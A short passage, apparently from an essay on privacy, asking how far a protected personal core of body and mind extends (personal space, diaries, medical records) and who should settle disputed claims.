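This test rules out incompatible claims, but it doesn't determine how large the core should be. Everyone in an uncrowded place could have half a metre of empty space around them, or a whole metre. The skin is an obvious line for the body, but the mind has no equally obvious one. Most people would include unspoken thoughts, but they might disagree about a diary, a medical record or a message stored on a company's computer.

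Someone other than the claimant has to settle these cases. A percentile rule could settle claims to personal space, provided nobody can invent extra members of the group. Questions about diaries and medical records are harder to put on a single scale, so a legislature or court would probably have to decide them. Companies that hold such records would then have reason to argue for a narrow definition of the mind, and people with something to hide for a broad one.
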